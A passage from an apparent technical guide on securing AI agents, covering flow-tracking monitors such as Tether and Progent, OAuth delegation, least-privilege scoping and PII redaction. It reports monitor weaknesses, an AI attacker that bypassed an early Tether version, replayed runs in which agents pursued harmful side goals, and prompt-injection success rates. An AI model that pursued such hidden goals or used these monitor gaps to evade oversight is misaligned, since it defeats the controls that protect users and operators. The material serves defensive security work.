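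Later systems extend these ideas to longer tasks and to groups of agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys several of them. GAAP keeps a history of what an agent has disclosed across tasks, and multi-CaMeL uses separate channels for instructions and data when one agent hands work to another. APPA searches for a permitted way to continue when a flow rule blocks the agent's current path. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that a program can verify a CaMeL plan before the plan runs. The program can check that something will eventually happen, which Schneider's monitors can't do because they have access only to the steps so far.

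### Why shell commands are hard to judge

CaMeL and FIDES work best with tools whose effects are known in advance. A call to `issue_refund` gives the amount and the account, and the tool does one thing, but a command shell runs whatever command the agent types. Programming agents depend on shells, and Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) note in *Flowsh* that agents also increasingly use them for office work, such as searching files or extracting text from PDFs.

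Suppose an agent asks to run `python3 tidy.py`. The command gives only the script's name. The script might sort a spreadsheet, delete a folder or send customer records to a website, and the agent may have written it a minute earlier. Even reading the script may not show what it will do, because its effects can depend on the files and settings it reads when it runs.

A list of forbidden commands does not solve this, because a program can copy or send a file in many ways. Schneider likewise noted that his rule against sending after reading works only if the monitor recognises every way to read and send, and that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

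The refund agent doesn't need a shell, so the bank should not give it one. If an agent does need one, software has to observe what each command does instead of inferring it from the command's text. But if the command runs normally, the monitor may detect a deletion or an upload only after it has happened.

### How Tether checks a command

Tether avoids this by giving each command a trial run:

1. Tether runs the command in isolation. The command can read the real files, but any changes it makes go into a temporary layer. A proxy, a program through which all network traffic passes, holds each outgoing request.
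2. It infers the command's effects from its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open, read or write files. It translates these into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even if it did not.
3. It checks each action against a stateful policy, meaning one that takes account of the labels as they stand after all the earlier actions.
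4. If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them. It decides on each network request during the trial run, since a command may need the reply before it can continue.

Tether stores a label σ(*f*) for each file *f* and a label T for everything the agent has read so far. Slightly simplified, its main rules are:

| Action | What Tether does |
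|---|---|
| the agent reads file *f* | T becomes T ⊔ σ(*f*) |
| the agent writes to file *f* | σ(*f*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ T |
| a command copies file *f* over file *g* | σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*) |
| a command uploads file *f* to an outside site | allow only if T ⊔ σ(*f*) ⊑ Public |

Copying a sensitive file doesn't change T, because the agent has not seen the contents. The agent can still upload other, public files. Once it displays the sensitive file, T becomes Sensitive and the agent can't upload anything to an outside site.

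Sistla and colleagues wrote their test policy in Lean and proved seven properties of it for sequences of any length, including that data labelled Secret never leaves the local machines. The proofs assume that Tether infers the command's effects correctly, which the researchers could only test. They ran randomly generated file operations through Tether and had an AI attacker try to get around the monitor. The attacker succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the researchers had fixed the gaps they found.

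### Tether's results

The researchers tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two test sets of system-administration and software tasks. In the harmful runs, the agent pursued a harmful goal alongside its assigned task. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope. Its false-denial rate was 2.3% on one test set (5 of 218 legitimate runs) and 5.0% on the other (69 of 1,372).

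They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed commands. The table combines both test sets.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Legitimate runs denied |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

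With Tether's policy in its instructions, Auto Mode made fewer false denials than Tether but missed 37 harmful runs. The model applied the list of permitted websites inconsistently and did not detect attacks hidden in scripts.

Of Tether's 74 false denials, 50 came from edits to protected system files that were not requested in the task, and 7 from contact with websites that were not declared in it. A firm might want to know about these 57 cases anyway. The other 17 came from reading secret files, for example with a command that searches every file on the machine. Tether has to treat the agent as having learned the secrets, even if the search only scanned past them.

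The perfect score probably overstates Tether's effectiveness somewhat. The researchers developed the policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs and improving the rules that did badly. They also set labels and permitted websites to suit each task's description, which a firm would have to do for its own tasks. A replay also can't show how a live agent would react to a denial.

Even a 4.7% rate of false denials could be a burden, because harmful runs are rare in ordinary use. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 runs would include 100 harmful ones. At the rates in the test, Tether would block all 100, along with about 4,700 legitimate runs, so about 98% of its denials would be mistakes.

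Flowsh, a similar system from Microsoft, asks a person to approve file changes and network requests that it can't show to be safe. It stores labels with the files, so they persist across sessions. Kim and colleagues compared it with a permissive sandbox, an isolated environment that also asked for approval when it couldn't guarantee safety. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. In a separate test without any approvals, none of 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded.

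### Harm that breaks no flow rule

Tether's results cover only runs in which it could follow every action. Sistla and colleagues also analysed other runs that they could replay, but they report these only as percentages of an unclear total, so readers can't tell exactly how many runs fell outside the scope.

Some runs required a judgement about the content of what the agent did (28.2% in one test set and 22.1% in the other). Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether can't yet track data through these, but it can detect when an agent is using them and block that use. Blocking databases would be a heavy restriction for a bank, where most useful work involves one.

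A monitor that decides only from actions and data labels cannot distinguish runs that differ only in content. Suppose an agent is updating the file that sets the bank's refund fees, and it enters $50 instead of $5. It has read a file it may read and written to a file it may change, and no data has gone anywhere it shouldn't. The correct edit would produce the same sequence of actions with the same labels, so the monitor must allow both edits or block both. If it blocks them, the agent can never update the fees.

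If the bank knows that fees never exceed $10, it can add a rule that checks the amount, but it can't write a rule for every way a permitted edit might be wrong. This is especially true of program code, where a small change can do a lot of damage. Sistla and colleagues suggest pairing Tether with a language model that examines the content. The model could catch some of these edits, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the model's judgement.

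## Agent identity and scoped permissions

A policy engine or monitor can check only the requests that reach it. An agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens it presents to other systems, determine what it could do by any other route. They also determine whose name appears in the records when something goes wrong.

### In whose name an agent acts

The bank could connect its refund agent to the payment system in three ways:

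| Credential | What the agent can reach | Whom the payment system's log names |
|---|---|---|
| an employee's own login | everything the employee can reach | the employee |
| a service account that several programs share | everything that any of those programs needs | the account, but not the program that used it |
| the agent's own identity, with authority delegated for one task | what the task needs, if the bank sets the limits well | the agent and the person it acted for |

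The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly share their credentials with agents. The bank then can't tell whether the employee or the agent took an action. An employee could blame the agent for a fraudulent refund, or be blamed for one that the agent issued. NIST considers this gap particularly serious for financial transactions and health information.

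Service accounts often use an API key, which works like a password for programs. The key doesn't prove who is using it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If four programs share a key and one of them leaks it, the bank has to replace it in all four.

An agent with its own identity is easier to trace and shut off, but most agents don't work this way. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents as acting by default as a single user with full access to every connected tool and all the data.

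Banks also face this problem when a customer's agent logs in. Daly (2026) reports in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked outside agents. The banks said they had difficulty distinguishing actions a customer had authorised from those of a rogue agent. When an agent uses the customer's password, the bank has little except the agent's behaviour by which to judge it.

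### A delegated request, step by step

Delegation gives an agent part of a person's authority without giving it the person's password. The usual method is OAuth, the family of standards behind the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, in which a server offers the tools and a client inside the harness calls them. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to agents.

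Suppose the bank offers its refund tool through an MCP server. Under the version of July 2026, the customer's $740 refund could go like this:

1. The client calls the refund server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply leads the client to the authorization server, which issues tokens. The reply should also list the scopes that the call needs, here `transactions:read` and `refunds:issue`.
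2. The client creates a random secret and opens the authorization server's web page, sending along a scrambled version of the secret. The customer logs in and agrees that the agent may read her transactions and request refunds for her. The authorization server returns a one-time code.
3. The client trades the code for an access token. It must also present the original secret, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it. The client names the refund server as the place where it will use the token.
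4. The client sends the token with the tool call. The refund server checks that the token is valid, that it has not expired, that the authorization server issued it for this particular server, and that it includes the right scopes.
5. The refund server now has to call the payment system. It may not pass on the token it received, so it obtains a separate one with a single scope, such as `credits:post`.
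6. The payment system makes the same checks on the new token and posts the credit.

The harness handles all of this, so the model never needs to see a token.

The customer's consent can limit the agent to her own records, but she can't authorise the bank to pay her. That authority has to come from the bank, which decides whether the refund agent may have the `refunds:issue` scope.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens, which limit the damage if one leaks. It also bans passing tokens on to other servers. If servers accepted each other's tokens, a token stolen from a minor tool, such as one that looks up branch opening hours, might also work at the payment system.

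MCP does not specify how the refund server gets its second token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, January 2020) standardised one way, in which a program exchanges one token for another at an authorization server. The program always presents a subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for. If it presents only that token, the result is impersonation, as Descope's *OAuth Token Exchange* explains, and the payment system would see only the customer's name. If the program adds an actor token that identifies the agent, the authorization server can issue a token with both names. The bank needs both to know later that an agent issued the refund, and for whom.

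The new token is not automatically narrower than the old one. The program can request fewer scopes, but the authorization server determines which ones to issue, so the bank has to configure the server never to add any. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a similar check in the harness when one agent delegates to another, to ensure that the permission used for an action is a subset of what the delegating agent holds. Ordinary code can do this without calling a model.

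Longer delegation chains are harder to record. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to show who is acting for whom across different types of token, so two suppliers' products may record the same chain differently. McGuinness proposed a common format, but it was an individual's draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026.

A bank also can't assume that every product that supports MCP follows these steps. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and servers that run on the same machine as the client usually take their credentials from that machine's settings instead.

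### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet issued a standard or a finished guide for agent identity. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from existing standards, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST took comments until 2 April on matters such as how to identify, authorise and audit an agent. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of the Identiverse conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

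The centre has since released a summary of the comments and now collects feedback on a rolling basis. NCCoE's web page for the project is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". In mid-November, the page still described the project as potential. At that point, the centre had not decided whether to build a demonstration or produce something else.

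In the meantime, a firm has to combine existing standards itself. Besides OAuth, the NIST post recommends SPIFFE, which gives each program its own verifiable identity, and DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key so a stolen token is useless without the key.

### Why a valid token is not enough

The payment system can verify every detail of a token and still carry out a refund that nobody wanted. Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company's compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. A user who had no access to those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler used a valid permission for a purpose that its owner had never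 intended.

A refund agent with a service account is in the same position as the compiler. The account can credit any customer, so if one customer talks the agent into paying a refund to someone else's account, the payment system accepts the agent's valid credential and pays. A delegated token helps if it names the customer and the payment system rejects credits to anyone else. The permission then comes with the request, which is close to the remedy Hardy favoured.

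Delegation can't prevent misuse when the action is within the customer's own authority. An agent misled by hidden text presents the same token as it would for a genuine claim. The token proves that the customer agreed to certain scopes at a certain time, but it doesn't record why the agent made this particular call.

### Scopes that are too coarse

A token with the scope `refunds:issue` permits a $740 refund to the customer's card. If the payment system checks only the scope, the token also permits a $14,000 refund, a refund to a stranger, and fifty refunds in a row. The bank could create a scope for each case, such as `refunds:issue:under500`, but it would soon have hundreds, and customers would have to understand them on the consent screen.

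Rich Authorization Requests, a newer addition to OAuth, let a client request a detailed permission, such as one refund of up to $740 to one account. NIST's post mentions them as a response to coarse scopes. The client must have these details before it makes the request, and the refund server must still enforce them. Otherwise, the policy engine still has to limit the amount and recipient.

Even a careful administrator may find that a task has no single smallest permission. Suppose the agent needs a customer's postal address. One permission covers the customer's profile, which includes her date of birth, and another covers her statements, which include her spending. Either permission would provide the address, and neither is contained in the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their office software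 and found such cases in 29.8–33.3% of tasks for Microsoft and 3.2% for Google.

Risk ratings are of little help in choosing between permissions. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) and one that reaches 355. Someone at the bank has to decide whether it is worse to expose a date of birth or a spending history.

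### How much excess access programs have

The most precise measurement of excess permissions comes from ordinary cloud software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions granted to 789 serverless applications, which run in short bursts on a cloud provider's machines, with the permissions their code needed. Of these applications, 47.7% had more than they needed. On average, developers had granted 683 permissions where 2.4 were enough, but a minority of applications with wildcards, which grant a whole family of permissions at once, probably accounts for much of that average. The medians were 9 granted and 1 needed.

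Agents are harder to measure because what they need depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026) studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. In 7,033 of its 16,743 test tasks (42%), a skill collected data or took actions that the task didn't require. The researchers built the tasks to test suspicious skills, so 42% is not an estimate for everyday use. Most of the excess came from the written instructions rather than the code, so a firm that reviews only a skill's code would miss much of it.

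*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) likewise found that MCP applications frequently had more access than they needed, often without the user's knowledge. The protocol has changed since the July 2025 study, but an MCP server's access to files and networks depends mainly on how its developer wrote it and where the firm runs it.

Finding out which permissions a server needs may be the easier part. *AgentBound* (2025) automatically generated a list of required permissions for each of 48 MCP servers and compared it with a list written by a person. The two agreed on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%) and were identical for 28 servers. A firm could use a generated list as a first draft and have someone check it before restricting the server.

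### Permissions that narrow during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets permissions for each task and adjusts them as the agent gathers information. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the tool's arguments, such as allowing `issue_refund` only for a certain account. A model writes the first rules from the user's request. After each tool call, but before seeing the result, the model decides whether the rules need updating, so text in the result can't influence that decision. If an update seems necessary, the model then reads the result and proposes new rules.

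A solver compares the proposal with the current rules. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows, and let P′ be the proposed policy:

- If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. Progent applies it automatically.
- Otherwise, the new policy allows at least one additional call, and Progent asks for approval.

For the double hotel charge, the initial policy might allow any refund to the customer's account. Once the agent has found the charge, Progent could narrow the policy to a refund of exactly $740 without approval. Expanding the policy to allow a transfer to another bank would need approval, even if the model had been tricked into proposing it.

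With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another collection of simulated attacks, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo would have needed approval.

In these tests, however, the software approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to imitate a careless user, but it means the results mostly reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The absolute benefit is also smaller for models that resist attacks better. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

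*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent policies by hand, and that malicious text in a tool's result may cause an update to relax the limits. The solver detects any update that relaxes the limits, but someone still has to refuse it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only the calls the task requires.

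### Permissions on data instead of tools

A rule about a tool covers only that tool. If a bank restricts an agent's use of `read_transactions` but the agent can also open the customer's statement in a web browser, the bank needs a second rule for the browser. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) avoids the need for a second rule by attaching permissions to the data.

Under AC4A, each application arranges its data in a hierarchy. In a calendar, for example, `Year(2026)::Month(June)` covers every day in June 2026. A permission combines an entry in the hierarchy with an action, such as read or create. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if none remain. If the user has granted access to June and the agent requests 20 June to 10 July, the July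 dates remain uncovered and AC4A denies the call.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with an agent that booked a flight. The agent had permission to read the calendar for June, but it could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights, but it needed the user's permission to make a particular booking and then a separate permission to read the credit card. The same permissions worked when the agent used websites, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of each page before the agent saw it. These case studies show that the mechanism works, but they do not measure how often it stops attacks or interferes with legitimate tasks.

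AC4A can't compare amounts, so a rule such as "checkout under $200" needs its own entry in the hierarchy, and the bank's $500 refund limit would too. The system also relies on the application's function to report what data a call needs. If the function reports only January for a call that reads until mid-February, AC4A will let the agent see the extra weeks. On web pages, any part that nobody has mapped stays visible.

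### Labels that the agent can't change

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets labels and rules for the whole system, and the programs running on it can't change them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents in a system called SEAgent. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive that is, and how private and trustworthy its output is. Agents and databases have labels too.

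While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which agent, tool or database has passed information to which, and checks it against its rules before each tool call. One rule blocks any tool above low sensitivity if the path leading to it includes an unverified agent. This rule addresses the confused deputy problem. Even if the refund agent is allowed to issue refunds, SEAgent blocks the call if an unverified agent from an outside supplier asked for it.

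No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, a similar test. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured false denials on a different set of tasks, API-Bank. The false denial rate was zero in tasks with one or two tools and 5.13% (two cases) in tasks with three or more. Labelling Wikipedia as untrusted caused both false denials.

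The low rate may not carry over to the bank. AgentDojo's banking tasks often require the agent to act on outside text, and an ordinary agent failed most of them under a comparable rule in the FIDES tests. Ji and colleagues tested the protection against confused deputies only in a case study, because no large test set existed.

Two design choices weaken SEAgent as a safeguard for payments. It allows any call that matches no rule, whereas Progent denies such calls. When a rule makes it ask the user, the user can also choose to always allow that pattern, which creates a permanent exception. The labels alone don't distinguish a $5 refund from a $14,000 one, so the bank would still need a separate limit on the amount.

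### When a permission is missing

Narrow permissions sometimes stop legitimate work. If a customer asks for a refund and then mentions that she has moved, an agent that can't change addresses has to pass her to an employee or ask for more access.

Under MCP's procedure for requesting more permissions, the server refuses the call and lists the scopes it needs, and the client requests a new token with those scopes added to all the ones it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing a permission it still needs, but the token accumulates permissions and by the end of the conversation may permit everything that any step required. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that the procedure covers only scopes and doesn't check how recently a person proved they were present.

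Servers also accumulate permissions over months. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes as they gain features and keep those scopes after the features are removed.

Agents may add to the pressure for wider access by choosing more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested which tool eleven models chose for tasks that either a low-privilege or a high-privilege tool could complete. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), the first call to each low-privilege tool fails with a temporary error. The researchers are concerned that an agent may then prioritize finishing the task and ignore a label that marks the other tools as more powerful. They also count completed tasks, since an agent that gives up makes fewer risky calls without being any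 safer. The bank can avoid relying on the agent's choice by withholding the more powerful tool.

Asking users to set the limits has not worked well so far. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study of 113 people without a software background that compared three ways to control an agent: approving actions one at a time, using an automatic mode, and writing rules in advance. Writing rules led to fewer permission requests than approving each action, but it blocked less overreach than either alternative and didn't reliably save time overall. A bank should therefore have its specialists set the refund agent's permissions and leave customers with simpler choices, such as whether the agent may see their transactions.

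Permissions that expire would limit how much access an agent accumulates. In AC4A, permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent given write access to move one meeting could delete another later that day. Sharma and Grossman suggest permissions that work only once, but they leave open who should decide when a permission expires. For a refund, the expiry point is fairly clear because the task ends when the payment system posts the credit. Monitoring an account for fraud has no such end point, so the bank would have to pick an expiry date and renew the permission by hand.

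## Redacting personal data

Permissions determine which records an agent can open, but a record it needs may contain personal details its task does not require, such as the date of birth in the customer's message about her hotel charges. Redaction software removes or replaces these details and leaves the rest of the text readable.

For data in a database, a tool that returns only the necessary fields is simpler than redaction, as with the hospital's booking agent. Redaction is more useful for free text, such as customers' messages and doctors' notes, because nobody knows in advance where a name or number will appear.

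### Where to redact

The harness can run redaction software at three points:

- Before the model receives text. This covers the customer's message and every tool result. It keeps the details from the company that hosts the model, and the model can't repeat what it never received.
- Before a tool receives text. If the agent emails the hotel about the double charge, the software can take the customer's card number out of the email.
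- Before the log receives text. A bank may keep its logs for years, and the staff who read them often have no reason to know a customer's date of birth.

A bank that redacts personal data only in its logs still sends customers' details to the model's provider. If it redacts only the model's input, the log may still contain the original message.

### How software finds personal data

The oldest way to find personal data is to search for patterns. Many payment cards have sixteen digits, so the software looks for sixteen digits in a row. Other numbers can have sixteen digits too, so it then applies a checksum calculation, which for card numbers is the Luhn check. Valid card numbers pass this check, and about nine in ten random numbers fail. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The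 total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, so it passes.

The checksum test for card numbers rejects any number with a single wrong digit, so if a customer mistypes one digit of her card number, the software may leave the other fifteen correct digits in the message. US Social Security numbers have no checksum, so the software has to rely on their format and on nearby words.

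Names and places have no fixed format, so developers find them with trained recognisers, which are fairly small models that have learned from text in which people marked the names and places. A general language model can also find them if its prompt asks for a list of every identifier in the text. It makes better use of context, but a bank needs to run it on machines the bank controls, because sending customers' messages to an outside company's model for redaction already discloses the data.

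Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, compared pattern matching, a trained clinical recogniser and a language model on nursing notes from an American hospital. Pattern matching alone found 25.7% of the identifiers, the recogniser 87.0% and the language model 95.6%. The recogniser and the language model together found 98.7%, mainly because the recogniser caught 19 of the 23 places that the language model missed. Pattern matching would probably do better on a bank's data, which contains more card and account numbers.

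Having the same language model check its own findings made the results worse. When Burkin asked it which findings were not really identifiers, it discarded about a quarter of the correct ones.

### Presidio

Microsoft's *Presidio* is an open-source toolkit that combines patterns, checksums and trained recognisers to detect personal data in text, such as a customer's message saying "Sarah Lind here. My card 4111 1111 1111 1111 was charged twice."

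1. Presidio's analyzer passes the text to a set of recognisers. One finds the card number by its pattern and checksum, and another labels "Sarah Lind" as a person.
2. Each finding consists of a type, a position in the text and a confidence score. Context words near a finding, such as "card", can raise the score.
3. The analyzer drops findings below a minimum score. Microsoft sets this minimum to zero by default, so the analyzer keeps everything unless the developer raises it.
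4. A separate component, the anonymizer, changes each finding in the way the developer has chosen for that type.

The developer has several options for the last step:

| Method | What the model receives | Who can recover the number |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | "My card was charged twice" | nobody |
| masking | "My card ending 1111 was charged twice" | nobody, from this text alone |
| type label | "My card [CARD] was charged twice" | nobody |
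| encryption | a scrambled string in place of the number | anyone with the key |
| token | "My card CARD-7F3A was charged twice" | anyone with access to the vault |

A vault is a separate database that links each token to the real value, and the model has no access to it. Presidio has built-in operators for replacing, redacting and encrypting text, and it can decrypt encrypted text with the same key. It doesn't include a vault, so a bank that wants one has to add it.

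Microsoft warns that Presidio is not guaranteed to find all sensitive information and recommends additional protections. How much Presidio misses depends on the text, so a firm has to measure this.

### What 99% recall leaves behind

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Recall is the share of the real identifiers that it finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real identifiers:

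recall = identifiers found ÷ all identifiers in the text

precision = identifiers found ÷ everything the detector marked

A detector with low recall leaves personal data exposed, and one with low precision removes text the agent needs, for example by mistaking the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a surname.

A detector with 99% recall misses 1% of identifiers. In 10,000 records, one per person, with five identifiers each, it would leave 500 of the 50,000 identifiers exposed. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that a record has at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, so about 490 people would have at least one identifier exposed.

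| Recall | Identifiers left | Records with at least one left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 41.0% |
| 95% | 2,500 | 22.6% |
| 99% | 500 | 4.9% |
| 99.9% | 50 | 0.5% |

Real misses are rarely independent. A detector that fails to recognise an unusual surname is likely to miss it every time it appears. In the extreme case, all 500 misses would be in the records of the same 100 people. Only 1% of records would be affected, but those people would have no protection, and the average would not show this.

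### Measurements on clinical text

Burkin's main test used short nursing notes and long discharge summaries, both with realistic fake identifiers in place of the real ones. Burkin's toolkit runs its language model inside the hospital and returns nothing if any of its detectors fails. The table compares two versions of the toolkit with three other tools.

| Tool | Nursing notes: recall / precision | Discharge summaries: recall / precision |
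|---|---|---|
| Burkin, patterns, recogniser and language model | 98.9% / 54.3% | 95.3% / 95.9% |
| Burkin, patterns and language model | 96.5% / 83.2% | 94.0% / 99.3% |
| Stanford/Penn, a trained recogniser | 96.1% / 63.6% | 73.8% / 98.3% |
| Philter, a rule-based tool | 91.5% / 6.7% | 99.4% / 72.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter, a trained recogniser | 32.9% / 59.2% | 28.8% / 96.4% |

The fullest version of the toolkit had 95.3% recall, but the summaries contained almost 60 identifiers each, so it still missed an average of nearly three per summary.

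The toolkit's precision was much lower on the nursing notes because they contained fewer than one identifier each on average. It removed a smaller share of the ordinary text there (0.57%, compared with 0.78% in the summaries). A firm that wants to know how much useful text it will lose should measure that share directly.

Stanford/Penn's low recall on the summaries came almost entirely from one group of names that Burkin generated to fill gaps in the original text. Stanford/Penn and both versions of the toolkit found more than 99% of the other identifiers. The difference in recall might therefore be smaller with real names.

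Even large language models miss many locations. *SHIELD* (2026) tested four models on a varied set of clinical notes and reports an average recall of 90% for the best ones, but none found more than 66% of locations. True recall may be lower than such tests suggest, because the human-made answer keys are also incomplete. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) describes identifiers that both the software and the answer keys had missed.

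Redaction by a language model is also much slower than a policy check. Burkin's model took 0.4 seconds to redact a nursing note and 7.5 seconds to redact a discharge summary. An agent that reads several long documents would face that delay for each one.

### Financial text, languages and names

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the tool of that name on 32 sets of mostly synthetic or news text and reports a recall of only 49% on English financial documents. The filter was good at detecting formatted items such as account numbers but missed personal details in ordinary sentences, such as an employer's name. Bank customers write in ordinary sentences, so this weakness matters more than the average recall suggests.

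Uppala measured a recall of 82% on synthetic medical text, whereas Burkin measured about 30% for the same filter. The difference probably comes from the documents and the kinds of identifier in them. Scoring does not explain it, because Uppala used the stricter rule, counting a finding only if its boundaries were exactly right. A hospital that relied on the 82% figure could badly misjudge how much personal data the filter would catch in its own notes.

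Presidio's results vary even more. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) looked for Social Security numbers in 1,773 documents. Presidio found 97% of the documents that contained one, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. But on *PIIBench* (2026), which pools many data sets and requires detectors to give the exact position and type of each item, Presidio's recall was 13%. It found none of the 23 card numbers, possibly because invented card numbers fail the checksum.

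*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on synthetic records in 25 languages. On the most sensitive data, such as health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, Presidio's recall was 7%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio has no built-in recogniser for many of these categories, so a firm could improve recall by writing its own. Presidio found only 2% of partial identifiers, such as a surname with an initial or the last four digits of a Social Security number, while the two language models found 78% and 84%.

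The Privacy Filter's performance can differ greatly between languages. Uppala measured it with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On customer-support messages, the filter scored about the same in English (0.60), French (0.62), German (0.60) and Spanish (0.65). On personal names in general text, it scored 0.40 in English but 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. It also scored only 0.05 in Italian and 0.07 in Portuguese, which use the same alphabet as English, so the alphabet doesn't fully explain the gap.

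Rules for local identifiers improve the detection of personal data. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) covered 13 countries or regions and more than 300 types of identifier. A combination of methods designed for those types reached 60.5% recall, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o alone, but neither figure is high enough for a bank to rely on.

Even within one language, a detector can also protect some people's names better than others. In *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), Xiao and colleagues inserted sixteen sets of names into the same clinical templates and ran nine de-identification tools on them. Most of the tools had significant gaps along most of the dimensions tested: gender, race, popularity and the decade in which a name was popular. These tools are now several years old, but the test is easy to repeat. A bank could insert its customers' surnames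 into sample messages and check which ones its software keeps missing.

### De-identification under HIPAA

US law gives hospitals two ways to take health data outside the HIPAA Privacy Rule, both described in guidance from the health department, HHS.

Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

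- names;
- places smaller than a state, except that the first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people;
- all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
- web addresses and IP addresses;
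- biometric identifiers and full-face photographs;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The hospital also must not know that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

Under expert determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge decides that the risk of an expected recipient identifying someone is "very small", and documents the analysis. The expert can consider who will receive the data and what else they could look up.

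Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove the identifiers and has no exception for an automatic detector that misses one in a hundred. Under Expert Determination, the expert can consider that error rate as part of the overall risk. HHS acknowledges that properly de-identified data carries a small risk of re-identification under either method.

A hospital may keep a code that lets it reconnect a record to the patient, but it must not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how the link works. A random token from a vault fits this rule, but an encrypted Social Security number appears to break it because the hospital derives the code from the number.

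Most agents can't work with fully de-identified data. An agent that books appointments, for example, needs the patient's name and the appointment date, both of which must be removed under the HIPAA Privacy Rule's Safe Harbor method of de-identification. Redaction can still limit the data that agent receives to the minimum necessary for booking, but the Privacy Rule continues to apply to the data that remains.

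### Pseudonymous and anonymous data in the EU

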